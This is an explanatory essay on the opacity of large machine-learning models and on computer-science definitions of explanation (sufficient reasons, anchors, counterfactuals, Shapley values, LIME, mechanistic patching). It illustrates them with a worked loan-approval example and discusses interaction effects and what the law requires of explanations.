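# Explaining Models with Many Parameters: Why Large Models Are Opaque and What the Law Requires

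## In what sense is a model with many parameters opaque?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function. A person chooses its general form, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, until its outputs fit past examples. The function then scores new cases. Lenders use such models to judge credit applications, courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and employers to filter job applicants. Some of these models have thousands of parameters and some have trillions. In the larger models, nobody can follow a decision by reading the parameters.

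A model is opaque when people with a stake in its output cannot tell how or why the model produced it. Opacity matters partly because a good score on test cases does not settle every question about a model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that people ask for explanations when the measured score leaves out something they care about. He gives the example of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The prediction was accurate because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have cut back the treatment that lowered their risk.

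The law gives people another reason to ask. The European Union's data protection regulation, for instance, refers to "meaningful" information about the logic of certain automated decisions. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) describes how lawyers have argued for years over how much this requires.

### From variables to an output

Suppose a lender approves any applicant who meets at least two of three conditions: an income above a threshold, no missed payments, and at least two years in the same job. One applicant has no missed payments but earns less than the threshold and started their job last year. The lender refuses the loan because the applicant meets only one condition.

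Income, payment record and time in the job are the variables (many authors write "features"), meaning the pieces of input information that the model uses. The rule also contains fixed numbers that are the same for every applicant. Written as arithmetic, it gives one point for each condition met and approves at two points or more:

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \geq 2$$

Each $x$ is 1 if the applicant meets the condition and 0 if not, so the refused applicant scores 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. A person chose the rule's fixed numbers, which are the weight of one point on each condition and the cut-off of two. When training sets such numbers, they are called parameters. Three yes-or-no conditions allow eight kinds of applicant, and the lender approves four of them, so anyone can check the whole rule in a minute.

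A credit scorecard works in much the same way with more variables and with weights that come from data. Fair Isaac Corporation, the company behind the FICO credit score, trains credit models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice, according to Lipton. The variables include the average age of the applicant's accounts, the ratio of debt and the number of late payments, each cut into ranges. With ten variables, the model multiplies each by its weight, adds the products to a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a probability:

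$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{10}x_{10})}}$$

Training finds the ten weights and the constant that best fit the records of past borrowers. An applicant could then work out the score with a calculator.

A boosted-tree model is harder to follow. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of questions, or splits. The lender's two-of-three rule fits into a tree with five splits, and the refused applicant passes through three of them: income above the threshold (no), no missed payments (yes), two years in the job (no). Boosting builds many trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A model of 500 trees, each five questions deep, can have 31 splits per tree, or 15,500 in all, and still use only ten variables. The number of parameters can be large while the number of variables is small, and vice versa.

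Neural networks contain no readable questions. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the standard design in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. The basic unit, a neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function. The output of one layer of neurons is the input of the next. The designers choose the number of neurons and how they connect, and training sets the weights. Training starts from initial values, measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, and changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Researchers then test the network on examples kept out of training. If it does well, they usually put it to use.

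Large language models are neural networks that take in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for each possible next token. Developers often don't disclose the size of their models, but some do. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters and described it as the largest model whose weights anyone may download, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Only 104 billion of those parameters are active for any one token, because each token passes through just 16 of 896 specialised blocks, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The French company Mistral has also released the weights of a language model with a trillion parameters.

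### Open to inspection and still not understood

Anyone can download the parameters that determine everything Kimi K3 computes. Reading them at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years. Computing a single token by hand, with one multiplication per active parameter and one second per multiplication, would take about 3,300 years. Someone who finished the calculation would have the correct output but little idea why the model produced it, because no parameter is labeled with its function.

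A useful account of opacity has to distinguish access from understanding. Jenna Burrell did so in a 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms that later writers still build on. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out her three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state hides the system to protect itself or to conceal something. The second is a lack of technical skill, because reading and writing code is specialist work. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which optimises over a very large number of dimensions, and the scale at which people reason. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which looks at opaque systems in medicine, calls this "cognitive mismatch".

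The three forms of opacity can occur separately. If a lender keeps a ten-weight scorecard secret, an applicant cannot see a model that would be easy to understand. If the lender publishes the formula, an applicant who doesn't know what an exponential is still can't follow it, though any statistician could explain it. Kimi K3's weights are public and many people can run the code, but the mismatch remains.

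As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, Burrell separated the forms of opacity because they call for different remedies. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and training or expert help deals with a lack of skill. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* holds that a system able to explain itself could ease the mismatch too. But an explanation short enough for a person to follow has to leave out nearly all of a very large computation, and it is an open question in each case whether what remains is still true of the model. The mismatch is the main subject here, and secrecy and skill come in only where they bear on it.

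*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when competent people could understand it but it has too many weights and connections for them to examine. It is opaque in principle when nobody, including the developer, is in a position to understand it. The paper finds that large models are very opaque in practice, which is hard to dispute given the arithmetic above. It also holds that machine learning will often bring opacity in principle, because training settles part of the program without a person overseeing the process or knowing which parts came from the designers and which from the data. This second claim is less secure. The argument shows that nobody knows beforehand what training will put into the weights, but it doesn't rule out finding out afterwards,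 which many researchers are trying to do.

### Lipton's three tests

"Transparent" is the usual opposite of "opaque", and Lipton splits it into three tests that a model can pass or fail separately.

Lipton calls the first sense simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The two-of-three rule passes this test easily, and a ten-weight scorecard passes with a calculator. The boosted-tree model shows why Lipton allows for two versions of the test, one based on the size of the whole model and one on the work needed to produce a single output. An applicant's case passes through five splits in each of 500 trees, or 2,500 comparisons, which would take about 42 minutes at one per second. Keeping all 15,500 splits in mind at once would be far harder. A language model fails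 both versions under any plausible meaning of "reasonable time".

Researchers who want a simulatable model have to limit its size, whatever its type. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough variables, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models meant to be readable, capped the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

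The next test is decomposability, which requires each part of the model to have a meaning of its own. A weight in a scorecard seems to pass, because it represents how strongly a factor such as late payments counts. A split in a single tree can be put into words too. It is doubtful whether a boosted model passes, because its four-hundredth tree only corrects the errors of the 399 before it, and its splits mean little without those earlier trees. The inputs also need a plain meaning, so a short formula over anonymous or heavily processed variables fails.

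Even a scorecard's weights, which are fully visible, can be misread. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably the people at most risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated, so without those other variables the weight on vaccination partly reflects their higher risk. The weight is therefore not simply "the effect of vaccination".

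The remaining test, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep neural networks had no similar guarantee, and that researchers did not understand why their training methods worked well. Ten years later, Stein and Raidl still list behaviour in training that surprises specialists, such as "benign overfitting", in which a network fits even the noise in its training data but still predicts new cases well. They trace the difficulty to features that training shares with complex systems in nature: small changes in the starting weights can lead to a very different network, the procedure feeds back on itself, and the result is sensitive to the training data. Since these features are basic to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl suggest that some of the opacity may be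 impossible to remove. This conclusion is tentative because their argument is conceptual and relies on an analogy with natural systems.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also takes its tests from Lipton, but it describes algorithmic transparency differently, as the case in which the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Kimi K3 might well pass the test under that wording, since its weights are public, but it fails under Lipton's.

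The training test probably matters least to the refused applicant, because a person who asks about a decision is asking about the finished function. If a neural network had learned the two-of-three rule and the lender could read it off, the lender could tell the applicant exactly why the application failed without knowing how training had found the rule. Stein and Raidl draw a similar distinction between "prediction opacity", which concerns the finished function, and "learning opacity", which concerns the process that made it, though they expect progress on the second to help with the first.

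### Explanations and what they are true of

A developer can respond to prediction opacity in two broad ways. The first is to use an interpretable model, whose workings a person can follow, such as the two-of-three rule or a short scorecard. The second is to keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training without changing the model. Lipton notes that post-hoc methods are attractive because they don't reduce accuracy. However, somebody has to check that a post-hoc explanation fits the model, whereas an interpretable model is its own explanation.

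Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole model: "the lender approves anyone who meets two of the three conditions." A local explanation covers one output: "your income and your short time in the job counted against you." Both are true of the example. The applicant will probably want the local one, but it leaves open how the lender would treat anyone else, or the same applicant a year later.

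That gap can be very wide for complex models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that local post-hoc explanations can be useful for every case only if the model's decision function is already simple, and proves a version of this for tabular data. Here "simple" describes the function, meaning the pattern of decisions. A network with a billion weights could in principle compute a function as simple as the two-of-three rule.

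Finally, an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does (Nannini and colleagues use "fidelity" for much the same property), while how convincing it is depends on the audience. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and another produced the verbal reasons. Researchers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its reasons could sound right even if they had nothing to do with how the first model chose. Lipton adds that people also give misleading explanations, as when an admissions office credits "leadership" for choices that are actually based on race or sex.

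Suppose the lender's refusal letter gives a false reason: "We do not lend to people with incomes below the threshold." The applicant will very likely believe it, because they do earn less than the threshold, the lender did refuse the loan, and a low income is a sensible reason to refuse one. But the lender would approve someone with the same income, no missed payments and five years in the job, because in this model the effect of income depends on the other two conditions (called an interaction). The applicant could not find the error from the letter alone. They would need to see the rule itself or the decisions on other people's applications.

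## What counts as an explanation in computer science?

The refused applicant wants to know why the lender turned them down. Computer scientists have several exact definitions of an explanation, and the content of the refusal letter would depend on which one the lender used. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, note at least five definitions with roots in philosophy. They choose the one they think best fits legal usage, which defines an explanation as an answer to a question. This definition is also useful for sorting the technical methods, because they answer different questions about the model.

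The lender's rule is small enough that we can work out all the answers by hand. We assume that the eight possible inputs are equally likely. The refused applicant has a low income, a clean payment record and a short time in the job. The table fixes some of these facts, lets the others vary, and gives the share of matching inputs that the lender approves.

| Facts held fixed | Matching inputs | Share approved |
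|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1/2 |
| Low income | 4 | 1/4 |
| Short time in job | 4 | 1/4 |
| Clean record | 4 | 3/4 |
| Low income, clean record | 2 | 1/2 |
| Clean record, short time in job | 2 | 1/2 |
| Low income, short time in job | 2 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

### What was enough for the refusal

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition as

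$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z$$

Here $x$ is the applicant, $S$ is the set of variables in the reason, and the left side is an input that takes the applicant's values in $S$ and any values at all elsewhere. Low income together with a short time in the job meets the condition, because the lender approves nobody who has both. Neither is enough alone. The pair is therefore a minimal sufficient reason, and it is the only one for this refusal. (Other papers use the names "PI-explanation" and "abductive explanation" for the same thing, as *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) records.)

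Some decisions have more than one sufficient reason. The refusal of an applicant who fails all three conditions has three minimal sufficient reasons, since any two failures are enough. *On the Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) allows the word "because" only where a decision has a single sufficient reason. By that standard, the lender may tell our applicant "because of your low income and short time in the job", but it may not use "because" with the applicant who failed all three conditions. For that applicant, Darwiche and Hirth would give the "complete reason", which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or".

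To compute these reasons, Darwiche and Hirth translate the model into a logical circuit that makes the same decision on every input, then derive the reasons from the circuit. This is easy for three conditions but can be very hard for a large model. The definition also allows no exceptions, so a single counterexample among the possible inputs forces another condition into the reason, which can end up listing most of the variables.

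Anchors relax the requirement. An anchor is a rule that is true of the case and that nearly always comes with the same decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, require

$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies the rule}\big) \geq \tau$$

The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and they set the threshold $\tau$ at 0.95. A rule's coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it, and among rules that meet the threshold, they prefer the one with the widest coverage. For the refused applicant, "low income and short time in the job" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4. If the lender lowered the threshold to 0.75, "low income" alone would be enough, with a coverage of 1/2. The refusal letter gave almost the same reason, which was false as written but would have been true with the words "in three cases out of four" added.

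The search for an anchor starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it draws random inputs that satisfy each candidate rule, runs the model on them, and keeps the candidate with the highest estimated precision. In the example, precision rises from 1/2 for the empty rule to 3/4 for "low income", and then to 1 when the search adds the short time in the job. Adding the clean record to "low income" instead would have lowered precision to 1/2. Adding a true fact can weaken a probabilistic reason, which is partly why such reasons are hard to compute.

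Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. For one loan, the anchor was a FICO score of 649 or less. For another, with a score between 649 and 699, the anchor also had to include the size of the loan. An anchor doesn't describe how the model behaves outside its rule, and its precision depends on who the applicants are. If hardly anyone on a low income had been in their job for two years, the precision of "low income" would rise even though the lender's rule had not changed.

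### What would have changed it

A person who still wants the loan will probably care more about what to change. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that leads to another outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find it by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

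where $y'$ is the output the person wants and $d$ measures the distance between the real input $x$ and the altered input $x'$. The search resembles training, except that it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. The refused applicant has two counterfactuals at equal distance: an income above the threshold, or two years in the job.

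They are equally near only because the example measures distance by the number of changed conditions. If income is measured in pounds and time in months, their distances depend on how many pounds count as much as one month. Wachter and colleagues showed how much this choice matters with a small network of 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for the change that would give each student an average prediction. Under plain squared distance, the search moved one student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. When they instead divided each change by the variable's typical spread and added up the results, the search left the grade averages alone and changed the exam scores. For the two Black students among the five they list, it also changed race to white, which is evidence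 that the network's predictions depended on race. But they point out that a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant.

The same gap appears in the loan example. Neither counterfactual includes the payment record, yet both depend on it staying the same. If the applicant gets a raise but misses a payment in the meantime, the lender will refuse again. Günther and colleagues distinguish "strong" counterfactuals, which are the nearest cases with the other outcome, from "weak" ones, which have the other outcome but may not be the nearest. In practice, common search methods guarantee only the weak kind.

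### How much each variable counted

Feature attribution gives each variable a number for its share in the output. The best-known version borrows from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to models under the name SHAP. The share of variable $i$ out of $n$ is

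$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where the sum runs over every set $S$ of other variables, and $v(S)$ is the average output when the variables in $S$ have the applicant's values. In the example, $v$ is the last column of the table. The formula imagines someone learning the three facts about the applicant one after another, and it averages the change that each fact makes over all six possible orders. For income:

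$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac14 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac16\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac16\left(0 - \tfrac14\right) + \tfrac13\left(0 - \tfrac12\right) = -\tfrac13$$

The four terms cover the cases where income is added first, second after the payment record, second after time in the job, and last. Time in the job also gets −1/3, by symmetry with income, and the payment record gets +1/6. The three values add up to −1/2, which is this applicant's output of 0 minus the average output of 1/2.

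Lundberg and Lee prove that only one attribution of this additive form, the Shapley value, has three properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing variable gets nothing, and a variable's share does not fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes more. The proof takes $v$ as given, but someone has to choose $v$. If the lender compares the applicant with a person who meets all three conditions instead of with the average, the shares become −1/2 for income, 0 for payments and −1/2 for time in the job. The clean record no longer gets credit because both people have one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list five such choices behind the common attribution methods and argue that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually an ill-posed question. That seems right here, since both sets of numbers are exact.

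An attribution doesn't show what would have happened if an input had been different. Given this applicant's income and time in the job, the payment record made no difference to the decision, even though its attribution of +1/6 might suggest that it nearly saved the application.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) reaches its numbers by a different route. It fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and asks only that it do so near the case in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, choose the surrogate $g$ that solves

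$$\arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The first term is the surrogate's error, weighted by $\pi_x$ so that inputs close to $x$ count more, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. In practice the method makes thousands of altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted linear formula with a limited number of terms.

With only eight possible inputs, there is no need to sample. If each changed condition halves an input's weight, the best linear surrogate gives 5/9 of a point for a sufficient income, 5/9 for time in the job and 4/9 for a clean record. If all inputs count equally, each condition gets 1/2. If the neighbourhood shrinks until only the nearest inputs matter, the numbers approach 1, 1 and 0. The payment record can therefore count as much as each of the other two conditions or almost not at all, depending on how the inputs are weighted by distance.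 The surrogate can also be wrong about the case it is meant to explain. With the halving weights, it gives the refused applicant an output of about 0.19, where the lender's rule gives 0. Lundberg and Lee found a particular set of weights that makes this kind of regression return the Shapley values, and with those weights the surrogate's output for the applicant matches the rule's.

An inexact surrogate can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". The word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but 99% of the training posts that contained it were in the atheism group.

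### What a small change would do

The gradient of a model lists the slope of its output with respect to each input:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

It is cheap, usually needing one forward and one backward pass through a network. Its weakness is that it covers only very small changes. Under the lender's rule an extra pound of income does nothing except right at the threshold, so the slope is zero for nearly everyone, and income appears not to matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object to gradients for this reason. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

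$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

To try both on the example, we need a smooth formula that agrees with the rule on all eight inputs. One is $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$. Its gradient at the refused applicant is 1 for income, 0 for payments and 1 for time in the job, so it is nonzero for the two features that the counterfactuals change. Integrated gradients from the midpoint, where every $x$ is 1/2, are −1/3, +1/6 and −1/3, the same as the Shapley values.

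This agreement does not always hold. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, because it sets the output, while the Shapley method splits the credit evenly. Each method follows from reasonable-looking axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

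### How the model got there

A mechanistic explanation describes parts inside the model and what they do, whereas the explanations covered so far concern only inputs and outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) follows the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. In a neural network, the parts may be single neurons or whole layers. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a connected group of parts that causes a particular behaviour.

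Consider two small networks that both make the lender's decisions. Network A has two neurons. One outputs the number of conditions met beyond the first, and the other outputs the number met beyond the second. The network subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's:

$$\max(0,\; x_1+x_2+x_3-1) - \max(0,\; x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$$

Network B has a neuron for each pair of conditions, which outputs 1 when the applicant meets both, and a fourth neuron that corrects the total when the applicant meets all three. The two networks give the same output on all eight inputs, so the refused applicant's sufficient reason, counterfactuals and Shapley values are the same for both. Their mechanistic explanations differ, because A counts conditions and B checks pairs. Sundararajan and colleagues make it an axiom that attributions must be the same for networks with identical outputs, whereas mechanistic explanations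 are meant to describe differences in how the networks compute those outputs.

Researchers can intervene on a part of a model to test whether it has the role that an explanation gives it. In activation patching, they run the model on one input but replace one part's output with the value it had on another input. In network A, the first neuron has the value 1 for an approved applicant who meets two conditions. Putting that value into the refused applicant's run changes the output from 0 to 1. Doing the same with the second neuron changes nothing, since its value is 0 in both runs.

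Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, ran a network that classifies recorded sounds on a recording of rain and replaced the output of one module in its first block with the values from a vacuum cleaner recording. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Replacing the output of the matching module in the second or third block also changed the answer.

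*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires mechanistic explanations to be both causal and falsifiable, and patching is one way to prove them wrong. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard, under which a simple description of the algorithm must match the causal structure of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises this standard as all or nothing, because it cannot grade a description that is mostly right. A network may also have more than one valid mechanistic explanation, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) urges researchers to consider how much uniqueness should matter. The applicant, meanwhile, cannot act on the fact that neuron 1 had a value of 0 unless someone translates it back into income, payments and time in the job.

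### What people want from an explanation

None of these definitions mentions the person who receives the explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) thinks this is a serious mistake. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complains that researchers in explainable AI mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

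Miller's main finding is that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative, which he calls the foil, unsaid. The refused applicant may mean "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", which the counterfactuals answer. Or they may mean "why did you refuse me but approve my neighbour?", where the neighbour has the same low income and clean record. The neighbour must have been in their job for at least two years, so the whole answer is time in the job. Income is not part of the answer, although its Shapley value is just as large. If the comparison were instead with an approved colleague who had a higher income and an equally short time in the job, income would be the whole answer. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller wrote with colleagues, argues that contrast makes explaining easier, because the explainer only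 needs to know the difference between the two cases.

People also rarely want every cause, and usually accept an explanation that selects one or two. They treat an explanation as part of a conversation, in which the explainer leaves out what the other person already knows. On this view, turning a list of Shapley values into an explanation still requires someone to choose from it with a particular listener and foil in mind. It's doubtful how much of this applies to law. Sovrano and colleagues note that a legal explanation need not fit one individual's way of thinking, and may address a category such as the "average" customer.

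Standards bodies use looser wording. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explainability" for a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors behind a result in a form that people can understand. The account of network A's neurons fits NIST's wording well, while the three Shapley values are closer to ISO's.

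### Two correct letters

Suppose the lender drafts two letters, both of them true. One reads, "We lend to nobody with your income and time in the job, whatever their payment record." The other reads, "We would have approved you with a higher income, or with two years in your job." The first presents income and time in the job as together enough for a refusal, while the second makes it sound as if either one was the problem.

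The two letters differ in what they reveal about the rule. Günther and colleagues judge an explanation by how far it narrows down the functions that the model could be computing. With three yes-or-no conditions, there are 256 possible functions, or rules, and 128 of them refuse this applicant. The first letter adds that the lender would also refuse someone with the same income and time in the job who had missed payments, which leaves 64 of the 128. The second adds instead that the lender would approve two other kinds of applicant, which leaves 32 of the 128. Neither letter contains the other's information, so an applicant who received both could not cite the difference as evidence that the lender had made a mistake.

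## Why do interactions among variables make a model hard to explain?

Both letters have to mention income and time in the job together because, under the lender's rule, the effect of a sufficient income depends on the other two conditions. A sufficient income turns a refusal into an approval for an applicant who meets exactly one of them, and it makes no difference to anyone else. In a model without interactions, a lender can state the effect of each variable separately.

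### Models that add up separate effects

An additive model computes a separate function of each variable and adds up the results. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, write it as

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_1(x_1) + \dots + \beta_k f_k(x_k)$$

Each $f_i$ depends on only one variable. It may be a smooth curve, a neural network or a set of boosted trees. An additive model made of boosted trees is called an "explainable boosting machine". If an applicant's income rises from £20,000 to £30,000, the output changes by $\beta_1(f_1(30{,}000) - f_1(20{,}000))$, whatever the applicant's other details are. A lender with 20 variables could publish 20 graphs, and applicants could read off how much each of their details raised or lowered the output.

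This works only for the sum itself. The ten-weight scorecard converts its sum into a probability, and each variable's effect on that probability depends on the other variables. Suppose one more late payment lowers the sum by 1. The probability of repaying then falls from 50% to 27% for an applicant whose sum was 0, but only from 98% to 95% for an applicant whose sum was 4.

A cut-off has a more abrupt effect. The lender's rule counts the conditions met, which is additive, but applying a cut-off to that count makes the decision non-additive. Bassan and colleagues show that a cut-off can also make exact explanations harder to compute, even for a model that is easy to read. When each variable takes one of a few fixed values, a computer can quickly find exact Shapley values for an additive score, even with many variables. Finding them for the yes-or-no decision belongs to a class of counting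 problems with no known fast method, although rounding the weights can make it manageable. If the variables are continuous and the component functions are neural networks or boosted trees, even checking whether a set of facts is a sufficient reason for the decision can be intractable.

### Counting the terms

Functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") separates interactions from single effects. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) describes it as a sum of functions of more and more variables:

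$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \sum_{i<j<k} f_{ijk}(x_i, x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

The constant $f_0$ is the average output. The single effect $f_i$ is how far the average moves once we know variable $i$. The effect of a pair is the average output given both variables, minus the constant and the two single effects. Effects of larger groups are defined the same way. If the variables are independent, the model has only one such decomposition, as *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025) notes. The variance of the output is then the sum of the variances of the terms.

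The lender's rule is small enough to decompose by hand. Let $z_i$ be +1 if the applicant meets condition $i$ and −1 if not, with all eight inputs equally likely as before. The rule becomes

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14(z_1 + z_2 + z_3) - \tfrac14 z_1 z_2 z_3$$

The three single effects and the three-way term each have a variance of 1/16, and the pair terms are all zero. Single effects therefore account for three quarters of the variance, and the interaction of all three variables accounts for one quarter.

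For the refused applicant, the single effects are −1/4 for income, +1/4 for the payment record and −1/4 for time in the job, and the three-way term is another −1/4. These four terms and the constant of 1/2 add up to 0. The Shapley values in the previous section, −1/3, +1/6 and −1/3, divide the three-way term equally among the three variables, which takes 1/12 off each single effect. Someone who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell that a quarter of a point came from the combination.

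Three variables allow seven terms besides the constant, and each further variable roughly doubles the number. In general, $d$ variables give $2^d$ terms, including the constant (*Fast and interpretable Support Vector Classification based on the truncated ANOVA decomposition*, 2024). With 20 variables, there are 20 single effects, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Counting all the larger groups, there are 1,048,575 terms besides the constant, which would take 12 days to read at one per second.

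A model's design can rule out many of these terms. The boosted model's trees are five questions deep, so no term can involve more than five variables. With ten variables, that still leaves 637 of the 1,023 possible terms.

### The same attribution with different remedies

Suppose two lenders ask only whether an applicant has a credit card and whether they have a car loan. Lender A wants some history of borrowing but not too much, so its model outputs 1 if the applicant has exactly one of the two. Lender B counts any credit against the applicant, so its model outputs $1 - x_1/2 - x_2/2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the applicant has a credit card and 0 if not, and $x_2$ is the same for a car loan. Both lenders approve applicants who score 0.75 or above.

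| Credit card | Car loan | Lender A's output | Lender B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1/2 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

An applicant with both a card and a loan gets 0 from each lender. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, both models have an average output of 1/2. The card and the loan then each have a Shapley value of −1/4 in both models, so the two refusal letters could contain the same numbers.

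Suppose the applicant pays off the car loan. Lender A's output rises to 1, so it approves. Lender B's output rises only to 1/2, so it still refuses. If the applicant then gives up the credit card too, lender B approves but lender A goes back to refusing. An applicant who gets rid of both because both have negative numbers will therefore be approved by lender B but not by lender A.

The functional ANOVA tells the models apart at once. All of lender A's variance lies in the pair term, while all of lender B's lies in single effects. Researchers have also extended Shapley values to groups of variables. For a pair, the version in Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, starts from the difference

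$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

where $v$ is again the average output given the known facts. For this applicant it is −1/2 for lender A and 0 for lender B. One extra number is enough here, but a lender with 20 variables would have to add 190 numbers to cover the pairs alone.

### How many variables people can combine

A full list of interactions would also be useful only if a reader could understand it. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) gave 30 academics bar graphs of made-up data on everyday topics and asked them to complete partial descriptions of what the graphs showed. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cake to frozen cake, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Further variables changed the size of that difference in turn. The problems had two to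 five variables, and participants had to consider all of them together, so they could not break a problem into smaller ones.

The academics were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Some said "I kept losing information", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005). Halford warned in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that people who face too many variables may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. Someone reading an explanation could easily do the same by treating an interaction as a list of separate effects.

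Thirty people doing one kind of task are not much evidence for an exact limit of four variables. But the participants were experienced in reading such data, so most loan applicants would probably do worse. People do seem able to handle interactions between two variables. In *Learning to Detect Patterns in 2x2 Graphs*, 416 adults learned by trial and error to classify graphs of two factors, and they beat chance more often when looking for the interaction than for the effect of a single factor.

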